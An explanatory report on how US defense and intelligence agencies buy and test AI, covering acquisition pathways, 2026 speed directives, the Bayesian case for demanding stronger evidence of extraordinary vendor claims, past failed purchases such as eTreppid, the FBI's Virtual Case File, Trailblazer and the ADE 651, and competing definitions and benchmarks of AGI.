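# Testing Extraordinary AI Claims in Defense and Intelligence Procurement

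## How defense and intelligence agencies buy AI, and what makes a claim extraordinary

Defense and intelligence agencies buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Analysts use it to find objects in satellite images, staff officers use it to draft and summarize documents, and commanders have begun to use it in choosing targets. Before an agency relies on a system, someone has to check whether it does what the seller claims. American procurement rules divide that job among several offices. Ordinary tests, such as counting a system's errors on a set of images, are enough to check most claims. They are not enough when a company claims that its system has general intelligence, meaning roughly that it can do any mental work a person can, or that a mathematical proof shows the system is safe. How well an agency can check such claims depends heavily on how it set up the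 purchase.

### From requirement to use

An Army office might want software that spots vehicles in drone video and flags them for an analyst. In the textbook sequence, the purchase starts with a requirement, which states what the users need, including which vehicles the software must spot, from what height, in what weather, and with how many false alarms an hour. A program office, which is responsible for the system's cost, schedule and performance, turns the requirement into a plan. A contracting officer, who has the legal authority to commit the government to a contract, issues a solicitation inviting companies to make offers. The agency compares the offers, and the contracting officer awards the contract.

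During developmental testing, the contractor and the program office check the unfinished system against its technical specification, which might require it to find 95 percent of the vehicles in a set of labelled video. Operational testing checks whether the system helps typical users do the mission under realistic conditions. Software that met its specification can still fail this test if analysts spend so long dismissing false alarms that they would have worked faster without it. The services have separate agencies for operational testing, including the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, so that a program office does not evaluate its own system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office independent of the programs being tested, oversees the agencies' operational testing. It approves the test plans of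 programs on its oversight list and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

Acceptance is the government's acknowledgment that a delivery conforms to the contract, and it normally obliges the government to pay. It is separate from the decision to field the system, so a vendor that delivers what the contract describes is normally owed payment even if soldiers later find the software useless. A buyer who wants payment to depend on a particular claim therefore has to write into the contract an acceptance test whose result decides whether the buyer takes and pays for the system. Before anyone uses the software, an official must also grant an authorization to operate, which is permission to run it on a government network. This authorization mainly concerns security, so a chatbot that gives wrong answers can still receive one.

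Agencies have to keep testing AI after fielding it, because a model's performance can decline as conditions change and because vendors keep replacing their models. Officials from several agencies made this point to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for its April 2026 review of federal AI buying, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is responsible for getting AI into use. According to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), its duties since 2022 include writing AI policy, removing barriers to adoption and spreading proven tools. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Deputy Secretary moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CRS calls this "an effective demotion". In Federal News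 Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, instead credits the move with letting the office work much faster. Adoption is still CDAO's measure of success, so unlike DOT&E, it has a stake in a model passing.

Intelligence agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency make their own purchases, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies and sets common policy. The geospatial agency belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It manages Maven, the best-known military AI program, which analyzes imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess.

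### Shorter routes, and products nobody asked for

The full sequence is slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the ordinary rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. Several routes are faster, but each moves or removes some of the buyer's opportunities to test.

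The simplest way for an agency to buy AI is to purchase a product that a company already sells to the public, often from a catalog with prices already negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA). Presidential orders issued in March and April 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. The buyer gives up some control over the terms. For example, disaster-planning officials who used an existing contract to meet a deadline found that they could not make the vendor do further testing after the contract was awarded.

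Middle-tier acquisition is a Pentagon pathway for building prototypes or fielding technology that already works, generally within five years. Programs on this pathway skip much of the usual paperwork for requirements and approvals. They can also avoid outside scrutiny. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

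Other transaction agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, and the Pentagon uses them for research, prototypes and production that follows a prototype. They attract companies that do not want to build government-style accounting systems or sign away intellectual property. In July 2025 the department gave four leading AI companies such agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The law allows an agency to move to production without another competition if it chose the prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, so whoever defines success for the prototype also largely decides whether the larger purchase goes ahead.

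Finally, an agency can buy AI as a service, paying for continuing access to a model that the vendor maintains rather than for a copy of the software. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm did. The arrangement suits a technology that changes monthly, but the model an agency tested in March may not be the one it is using in June.

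GAO also examined whether the agency or industry initiated AI purchases, the part of its review most relevant to unusual claims. It studied 13 AI acquisitions at four departments and agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Some began with an agency's need. In others, industry offered a capability to an agency that had stated no requirement for AI. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had offered as an extra and the agency had not requested. According to GAO, an agency gets new capabilities sooner through such deals, but without terms written for AI it runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

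The chatbot is a small civilian case, and GAO warns that its sample does not represent federal buying as a whole. But Maven had a similar gap, because the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials later found it hard to hold vendors to account. Every later test depends on the requirements. If a vendor offers a finished product and the agency has not written down what it needs, testers can only compare the product with the vendor's own description of what it does.

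Agencies can partly offset their disadvantage by testing products before they commit to large contracts. Maven's managers began giving several vendors small contracts and trying out their products before awarding larger ones. GSA runs a set of reliability tests on competing models before it awards multi-year contracts for its government-wide chatbot service. Such lessons do not spread easily, though. None of the four agencies required its staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, and officials told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy it.

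### The speed directives of 2026

Two documents from 2026 push agencies toward the faster routes. The first is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. (Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. His reasoning is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what its users intend.

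The same memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting, authorizations to operate, and test and evaluation. The board can waive tests that only department policy requires, but not those required by law, such as the operational testing that a major weapons program must go through before full-rate production. A chatbot subscription is unlikely to count as a major weapons program, so the board can probably waive most of the testing that would apply to it.

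Practice has lagged behind the 30-day target. When the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said other companies' models would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT was approved only for unclassified work, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Adding a new vendor takes more work than updating a model already in place, so the delay does not show that updates can't be made within 30 days.

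The later document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation (fitting commercial or open-source AI to government use), assurance and accountability. It gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence elements 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors. The Director of National Intelligence and, on behalf of the Secretary of War, the National Security Agency's director were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security work by the same date.

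The president's memorandum tells officials to write test methods but does not say who must apply them to a given model before use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) is therefore right, in one important respect, to criticize the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance. The paper also criticizes it for demanding new models within a month, but the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's January strategy. The memorandum gives no such figure and refers to access "without delay".

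On May 1, between the two documents, the War Department widened its choice of suppliers by announcing agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX by then included xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

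Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had relied on until then, is missing from the list. The company wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the designation that month (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*), and in October a group of former officials asked it to reconsider. The dispute was over terms of use, not whether Claude worked, so a vendor's presence on or absence from the list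 is poor evidence of what its models can do.

### Extraordinary claims

A vendor's claim is extraordinary if it is unlikely given what is already known, or so broad that no ordinary demonstration could establish it. "Our software finds trucks in drone video" is an ordinary claim, because many products do that and a buyer can find out roughly how well this one does by testing it on new video for an afternoon.

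The more abilities a claim covers, the less likely it is to be entirely true. Suppose a buyer is 95 percent sure that a system has each of twenty unrelated abilities. The buyer should be only about 36 percent sure that it has all twenty, because 0.95 to the twentieth power is about 0.36. A claim of general competence covers thousands of abilities, many of which nobody has listed, and a demonstration can sample only a few, which the vendor usually picks.

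How much proof the buyer needs also depends on the cost of being wrong. There are two ways to be wrong: false acceptance, which is buying a system whose claim is false, and false rejection, which is turning away one whose claim is true. If false acceptance would do nine times as much damage, the buyer should hold out until the claim is at least 90 percent likely, or odds of 9 to 1. Bayes's rule then gives the strength of evidence required:

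odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach 90 percent probability, a claim that starts at even odds needs a ratio of 9, and one that starts at 2 percent, or 1 to 49, needs 9 × 49 = 441. A demonstration that would succeed one time in ten even if the vendor's claim were false supplies a ratio of 10 at best. Hegseth's sentence about speed and alignment is a judgment about how bad it is to accept a false claim compared with rejecting a true one, and it lowers the probability a buyer should require. If the two errors were equally bad, the buyer could accept a claim at even odds, but the 2 percent claim would still need a ratio of 49.

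Claims of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are extraordinary mainly because they are so broad. In December 2025 the Tokyo company Integral AI announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". Because the company used its own definition of AGI, even a reader who accepted every result it reported could not tell how well the model would do, say, an intelligence analyst's job.

A claim that an AI system is provably safe suggests mathematical certainty about a system that has to work outside mathematics. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services, now one of the eight vendors on classified networks, launched a tool that checks a model's answers against formal rules. The company promised "provable assurance" in detecting false statements, but the same announcement put the tool's accuracy at up to 99 percent. A valid proof has no error rate, so the errors must come from outside the proof, for instance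 from the step that translates ordinary English into logic. Even for this claim, which is much narrower than a claim that a whole AI system is safe, a buyer has to ask exactly what the company proved. Amazon was addressing the general market, not answering a defense solicitation, but a vendor can use the same words in a bid.

Buyers cannot simply dismiss extraordinary claims about AI, because expectations of what it can do go out of date. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13 percent by June 2022. The actual best score was about 50 percent, which a company would have seemed reckless to promise a year earlier. Military use has also outpaced expectations. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude,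 working through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A contracting officer in 2020 would have had good reason to doubt a claim of that pace, though the figure does not measure the quality of the targets.

False rejection is harder to see than false acceptance because it leaves no failed system for an auditor to examine. One official, speaking anonymously to Vincent, gave an idea of how much time it can waste, saying that with a paid Claude subscription at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

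## Past purchases of technology that did not do what was claimed

Court opinions, audits, hearing transcripts and one criminal conviction document four false acceptances from the 2000s well enough to compare them. In two, the products were fake or many officials came to believe they were. In the other two, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) paid for real development work but never got the system they wanted.

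### Dennis Montgomery and eTreppid

Dennis Montgomery, a California programmer, helped found eTreppid Technologies in 1998 with Warren Trepp, a Nevada investor. They hoped to colorize old films with software that Montgomery said could pick out patterns and objects in moving images. Hollywood showed little interest, as did the Las Vegas casinos that Montgomery hoped would use it to catch cheats. But the Special Operations Command and the Air Force wanted software that could recognize people and other targets in video from Predator drones, and they awarded eTreppid almost $10 million in contracts. *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (Lichtblau and Risen, 2011), a New York Times investigation based on documents and more than two dozen interviews, reports that figure and puts the total that Montgomery and his associates received at more than $20 million.

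The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was interested in Montgomery's stranger claim that the software could find letters and numbers hidden in broadcasts by Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network. Much of what the public knows about this episode comes from one reporter, James Risen, who retold the story in his 2014 book *Pay Any Price*. Montgomery sued him for defamation. In *Montgomery v. Risen*, the trial judge, Contreras (2016), summarized the book's account as background, not as his own findings.

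In that account, CIA officials visited eTreppid's offices in Reno in late 2003 to watch the software work. It produced strings that looked like flight numbers, such as "AA" or "UA" followed by two or three digits, and others that looked like map coordinates. Donald Kerr, who ran the agency's science and technology directorate, believed that al-Qaeda had planted them and persuaded the CIA's director, George Tenet, to take them seriously. Montgomery says that the CIA came to him and asked him to analyze the tapes, and that the idea was not his.

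In December 2003 Tenet warned President George W. Bush that al-Qaeda was targeting particular flights from France, Britain and Mexico around Christmas. Bush ordered the flights grounded or turned back. A former senior CIA official recalled that people at a White House meeting the following week briefly discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic. Tom Ridge, who had been Secretary of Homeland Security at the time, confirmed to NBC News in 2005 that there had been no secret messages. He still defended raising the threat level, and said the CIA's analysis was not the only reason for it.

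Grounding the flights could not test the warning, because the absence of an attack could have meant either that the grounding had prevented one or that the codes were not real and no attack was coming.

French officials, whose country's planes had been grounded, demanded to know where the warning came from. The CIA eventually told them, and French engineers examined the claim. Daub (2014), in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*, writes that French officials demanded the software and gave it to the engineers, while according to the book, a French firm reverse-engineered the technology. In both accounts, the French found that an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to hold hidden messages.

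The French study is secret, so outsiders cannot check its calculations, but the basic test is simple. A concealed message has to be stored somewhere in the picture, so an engineer can work out how much room the picture has and compare it with how much the message would need. This requires recordings of the broadcasts, which anyone with a satellite dish could have made, and no help from the vendor. The CIA could have run this test before Tenet went to the president.

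The military had relied on demonstrations, and Montgomery's former colleagues say he rigged them. Trepp told the FBI about a test in which Montgomery stood in a field with a toy bazooka while officers indoors watched a screen to see whether the software would spot it. According to Trepp, Montgomery used a hidden phone to signal an employee, who pressed a key to display a picture of a bazooka. Trepp had fallen out with Montgomery over money and was repeating what employees had told him, but several employees also told investigators in 2006 that Montgomery had manipulated tests. Montgomery says they lied and that the Air Force issued a report verifying the tests.

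If Trepp is right, the bazooka would have appeared on the screen whether or not the software worked, so the demonstration had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that it did. The officers could have guarded against this by running the computer themselves and deciding, out of the vendor's sight, when someone carried the bazooka.

Lichtblau and Risen report that CIA officials came to believe in 2003 that the technology was fake, but apparently nobody told the Special Operations Command, which had a contract with eTreppid. Former officials said that the CIA never assessed how the mistake happened, and that it promoted Kerr and others who had overseen the work. John Brennan, who in 2003 had run the center that distributed terrorism intelligence across the government, gave the closest thing to an official verdict in 2013, when he told the Senate in writing that the technology "was determined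 not to be a source of accurate information".

By then Montgomery had broken with Trepp, found a new backer, Edra Blixseth, and sold the software to the government again through their company, Blxware. In late 2008 an Air Force contracting officer, Joseph Liberatore, began negotiating a $3 million no-bid contract with Blxware. In emails that the Times obtained, he called himself one of the "believers", acknowledged that other agencies were skeptical, and wrote that if they examined the deal, "we are all toast". The Air Force appears to have used the software in January 2009 to look for Somalis it thought were plotting to disrupt President Obama's inauguration. Within days, intelligence officials said the threat had never existed. The Air Force canceled the contract in May because Blxware had not met its expectations.

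As far as the public record shows, no American agency examined the product itself before acting on its output. There was also no procedure for passing the CIA's doubts on to the next buyer. Liberatore knew roughly what those doubts were, and could keep the skeptics away from the contract just by not asking for their opinion.

### State secrets and the suit against Risen

When Montgomery and Trepp went to court over the software, the government acted to keep details of its use out of the case. The Bush administration invoked the state secrets privilege for some of them, which lets the executive withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. In 2008 officials spent three days removing references to the technology from the home computers of Montgomery's lawyer. The Obama administration continued the policy, and in late 2010 federal judges in Montana and Nevada issued protective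 orders for classified material.

The Justice Department said it had invoked the state secrets privilege to protect national security. Michael Flynn, a lawyer who had represented Montgomery and later turned against him, said the department was covering up an embarrassment. That would have violated the department's own rules. *After Spending on Dubious Technology, U.S. Invokes State Secrets to Keep Details* (Wang, 2011) cites a 2009 memorandum in which Attorney General Eric Holder ruled out using the privilege to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. The privilege claim alone cannot show whether the department or Flynn was right, because the way an agency used a worthless tool might still reveal something about real operations. Montgomery, unlike Flynn, concluded that the secrecy showed how seriously the government took his work.

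As of 2011, prosecutors had not charged Montgomery with any wrongdoing over the contracts, and the government had not tried to get its money back. An FBI investigation into whether he had stolen data from eTreppid had collapsed after a judge ruled that agents had searched his home improperly. In November 2010, Montgomery was asked under oath whether the software was a "complete fraud", and he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

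Montgomery sued Risen and his publisher in February 2015. In American law, a person who sues over statements on a matter of public concern has to prove that they are false, so Montgomery needed evidence that the software worked. Risen's lawyers asked for a copy, but Montgomery objected that it was confidential and irrelevant. That August, two days before a hearing on the request, he gave the FBI a large collection of computer drives for an unrelated investigation, and then said that his only copy was among them. The FBI offered to help and asked him where to look among what he said were 51.6 million files, but he never told them. In October he swore that he did not believe he had had access to the software or given it to the FBI.

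Contreras ruled for Risen in July 2016 without a trial. He saw "serious reason to doubt" that the software was classified, Courthouse News reported, but he did not think the question mattered. Either way, the record contained neither the software nor any other means of confirming whether it worked.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling in November 2017. Pillard (2017), writing for a three-judge panel in *Montgomery v. Risen*, called the product "software that could never be verified". A Nevada court had already imposed a penalty of $2,500 a day on Montgomery for withholding the software in a dispute with his former company, and he had settled that case without producing it. Pillard added that Montgomery could have offered other evidence, such as a detailed sworn description of the software or testimony from the witnesses who he said would support him.

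The judges found that Montgomery, who had the burden of proof, had given a jury nothing to assess, but they did not find that the software was fake. He stands by the technology, and testified that it "did work, does work, and is still being used successfully" by the government. The judges expected him to produce the software, or at least describe it in detail, and would not take his word instead. A procurement office could place the same burden on anyone who claims that their software works.

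### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The Virtual Case File was real software that was supposed to become the FBI's system for managing investigations, as part of a modernization program called Trilogy. The best account of it is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005).

In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large government contractor, to improve its five main investigative programs, chiefly by giving the obsolete case system a web interface. After the September 11 attacks the bureau decided it needed an entirely new system. Electronic files would replace paper ones, and agents could search every case at once, attach photographs and documents, and eventually find links between investigations. The FBI also moved up the first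 delivery from June 2004 to December 2003.

SAIC delivered the software on time, but the FBI refused it because it was not a functional system and did not meet the bureau's requirements. Officials listed 17 problems, which SAIC had corrected by March 2004, but significant work remained, including on security and records management. At the end of 2004 the bureau received a prototype for a trial in Louisiana. Agents could use it to approve documents electronically and load them into the old case system, which still created paper files. An FBI official said in January 2005 that only a tenth of the planned capability was complete, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The expected cost had meanwhile risen from $119.2 million to $170 million.

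The FBI was right to refuse the delivery, but it did so too late to save much money. It had used a cost-plus-award-fee contract, in which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and can add a fee for good performance. The contractor must make its best effort but does not have to succeed. This contract also lacked firm milestones and penalties for missing them. The FBI had chosen this type of contract because it wanted to start quickly and had not yet worked out what it needed.

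The FBI still did not know what it wanted from Trilogy. One project manager estimated that the project's scope grew by about 80 percent. Five chief information officers, some of them acting, and ten project managers came and went in about three years. In testimony printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), Arnold Punaro of SAIC, the contractor, said that FBI agents would describe what they wanted, look at what the developers made, reject it and ask for something else. He said this had prevented SAIC from defining acceptance criteria until the summer of 2004. The contractor and the auditors had opposing interests, but they agreed that the requirements kept changing.

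Punaro also admitted that SAIC had made a mistake. The FBI had wanted the whole system designed, built and installed within 22 months, with every office switching over at once. SAIC thought this was risky but agreed without taking its concerns to the FBI's director.

Before deciding what to do with the software, the FBI asked the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the Air Force on space systems, to review it. Between August and December 2004, the corporation's engineers examined the design documents and source code of the version SAIC had delivered a year earlier. They traced samples of the requirements through the design, code and tests, and found gaps at every stage. They concluded that the software's "true capability is unknown and may be unknowable" without much more work, and recommended discarding it and starting again with commercial products.

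Aerospace's findings on speed show how a test can make a product look better than it is. SAIC had reported results only for the simplest transactions, on a database far smaller than the real one, and without the security feature that controls which records each user may see. Even under these conditions, some transactions were too slow. Aerospace estimated that with everything switched on, the worst delays would exceed the limit by thousands of percent. SAIC gave the target response time as three seconds, so exceeding it by 2,000 percent would mean waiting about a minute.

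Aerospace acknowledged that its review had limits. Its engineers received none of SAIC's test results except the database measurements, they spent only one day at SAIC's site, and reviewing documents tends to turn up more faults than a conversation would. SAIC called the report flawed and said that its new prototype had met 100 percent of the FBI's requirements. Both companies may have been right. The prototype was much smaller than the system Aerospace reviewed, which SAIC had delivered in 2003, and the FBI had finally agreed to a fixed list of requirements for the prototype.

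The FBI abandoned the Virtual Case File in 2005 and turned to a replacement called Sentinel. The Virtual Case File had lacked stable requirements, so nobody could write an acceptance test for it. Internal reviewers told the bureau within months of Trilogy's start that its requirements were undocumented and its baseline was not frozen, but managers did too little about it. In May 2004, five months after the failed delivery, FBI Director Robert Mueller testified to Congress that the bureau was "on track to deliver elements" of the system by the end of the year. The prototype arguably made that true, but as Senator Patrick Leahy complained, nobody listening would have guessed that the project was failing.

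The FBI did better with a small system for writing and distributing intelligence reports. It settled and froze the requirements first, adapted software it already had, and finished in six months for $350,000. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General cautioned that this was a much simpler job than managing cases, so its success is only weak evidence that freezing the requirements would have saved the larger project.

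### The NSA's Trailblazer

By the late 1990s, the foreign communications that the NSA intercepts were moving onto digital networks faster than the agency could follow, so it started a program called Trailblazer. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), the program began in fiscal year 2000 and was to produce an integrated system, largely from commercial technology, that would begin operating in fiscal year 2009. The NSA ended the program in 2006 without producing the system. Press reports have put the cost at more than $1 billion, but the Defense Department blacked out the official figures when it released the audit.

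The audit began with a complaint to the department's fraud hotline alleging that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer and disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs. ThinThread, the other system in the audit's title, was a smaller project from inside the NSA, and its supporters thought it could do much of the job sooner.

The National Center for Applied Technology, an outside group, reviewed Trailblazer in July 2001, long before the auditors did. An NSA official invited the same team back for a brief second review that December. The team noted changes in management and purchasing strategy that seemed likely to address conflicts it had identified in the summer. Most of its findings are blacked out, but it had evidently found serious problems by the program's second year.

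When the auditors reported in December 2004, the NSA's director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. The director had a point, since few people outside the NSA could judge such a system, but an agency that relies on its own experts to judge its own program has no tester independent of the buyer. The inspector general was independent, but arrived more than four years after the program started and could only recommend changes. The people who complained reached someone outside the NSA, but nobody who was both able and willing to change the program's course.

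Trailblazer is the weakest of the four cases as technical evidence because of the redacted passages. Outsiders cannot compare its results with those of ThinThread, whose supporters also had a stake in the argument, and a hotline allegation of fraud does not establish that fraud occurred. The public can, however, see how the NSA responded to criticism.

### The ADE 651 bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swiveling antenna. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed it could detect explosives at a distance. It had no power source and no parts that could detect anything. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on it, and soldiers and police used it at checkpoints in place of physical searches.

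A small tilt of the wrist makes such an antenna swing, so users who know where the explosives are, or think they know, can move it without meaning to. An honest demonstration can therefore look convincing. To find out whether the device works, a tester hides explosives in one of several boxes, has someone who does not know which one search with the device, and counts the successes over enough trials to rule out luck. The ADE 651 did no better than chance in scientific tests. In 2010 Thailand's government ran this kind of test on a similar device, the GT200, using four boxes. The device found the explosives in 4 of 20 trials, compared with about 5 expected from guessing.

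The GT200 and ADE 651 were fake bomb detectors. Thailand bought hundreds of GT200s and Iraq bought ADE 651s, although a blind trial before purchase would have cost almost nothing. A London jury convicted James McCormick, who sold the ADE 651, of fraud in 2013, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, but the ADE 651 stayed in use at Iraqi checkpoints until 2016.

### Fraud, overoptimism and poor requirements

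Writing a better requirement does little to prevent fraud. McCormick would have promised to meet any standard. If a seller may be lying, the buyer has to see the product and run tests that the seller cannot influence. The buyer also has to tell other agencies the result so that the seller cannot move on to the next one. McCormick is the only proven fraudster in these cases. The evidence suggests that Montgomery also committed fraud, but no court has decided the question.

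Overoptimism is harder to spot because the people involved are sincere. General Victor Renuart, a former head of the military's Northern Command, told Lichtblau and Risen that he had seen many people who believed their technology was a breakthrough when it was not. SAIC and the FBI both agreed to a 22-month schedule that SAIC later called too ambitious. Liberatore's emails suggest that he believed in what he was buying. An optimistic vendor will usually cooperate with a test, so the difficulty is getting one done early and having the result judged by someone whose career does not depend on it. Small deliveries help because each one shows how unrealistic the plan has become before the buyer has spent most of the money.

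A purchase can fail because of poor requirements even when the vendor is honest and the tester is independent. The inspector general recommended that the FBI freeze its critical requirements before signing another contract. Punaro, defending SAIC, cited the National Research Council's view that nobody can foresee all the requirements of a large system. The Louisiana prototype suggests that a buyer can reconcile the two positions by freezing the requirements for one small piece at a time. SAIC delivered the prototype within its budget, although it did very little.

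A buyer cannot tell from a sales pitch which of these problems it faces, because a fraud and an enthusiast may give the same demonstration with the same confidence. It makes sense to begin with checks that work against fraud, such as a blind trial on the buyer's own material, because they are often inexpensive and an honest vendor loses little by them. These checks would not have saved the Virtual Case File, because its makers were not hiding a fake product.

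These four cases show that capable agencies can go without elementary checks for years. The Al Jazeera codes and the bomb detectors are the most instructive, because in both someone eventually ran the missing check and got a clear answer, but only after the buyers had acted. The four were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often a missing check leads to failure. That would require a count of the purchases that lacked the same checks and turned out well, and nobody has published one. Three of the four are American programs from the years around September 11, when money was plentiful and officials were frightened. None of the four involved a modern AI model, or a claim of mathematical proof like the one made for Britain's VIPER microprocessor.

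## Turning a claim of general intelligence into a testable requirement

The FBI could not write an acceptance test for the Virtual Case File because it had not settled what the software should do. A buyer of "general intelligence" has a harder problem, because researchers do not agree on what the phrase means. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that it and its rivals were already artificial general intelligence. Google DeepMind's scale placed ChatGPT at the lowest level for AI systems, and a 2025 scoring scheme gave GPT-4 27 points out of 100. These three assessments can all be right because they differ on how many tasks count, which people the system has to match, and whether it has to learn new tasks.

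### Definitions and their scoring rules

The DeepMind scale comes from "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which compares nine earlier definitions. One, from the 1997 article on military technologies in which Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI, covers machines usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out anything that has no price. Another common definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, but it does not specify which tasks or which people.

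Morris and colleagues grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. "Competent AGI" has to match at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Skilled adults are people who already have the relevant skill, so the scale compares a system's English prose only with that of fluent writers. The scale excludes physical tasks but includes learning new skills. Because it requires success on only "most" tasks, a system could fail two in five and still qualify, and the agency might need those two. There was also no standard set of tasks for assigning the levels.

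DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), offers a plan for such a set. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. The plan would test each with private tasks, have an outside party audit the results, and give people the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. But the human comparison group has changed to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so a system could beat most of them at reasoning and still be worse than most working intelligence analysts. The plan is also unfinished. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and it reports large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention and social cognition.

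*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

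Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Under this rule, a system could score 90 while being unable to retain anything from one day to the next, which would make it a poor analyst of a conflict that lasts for months. Hendrycks and colleagues publish all ten scores, so a careful reader can see the zero, but a vendor can quote only the total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule that suits a contract better. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of tasks clears that family's threshold, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory.

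### ARC-AGI and the effect of the test setup

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests, defines AGI by learning. An AGI would be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, consists of small games on a colored grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

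level score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. The scoring caps the credit for beating the human and gives later levels more weight. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human action count is roughly the median among those who finished the level. The foundation kept any game that at least two of the ten solved, so a typical person might not solve every game, although the foundation says that humans can solve them all.

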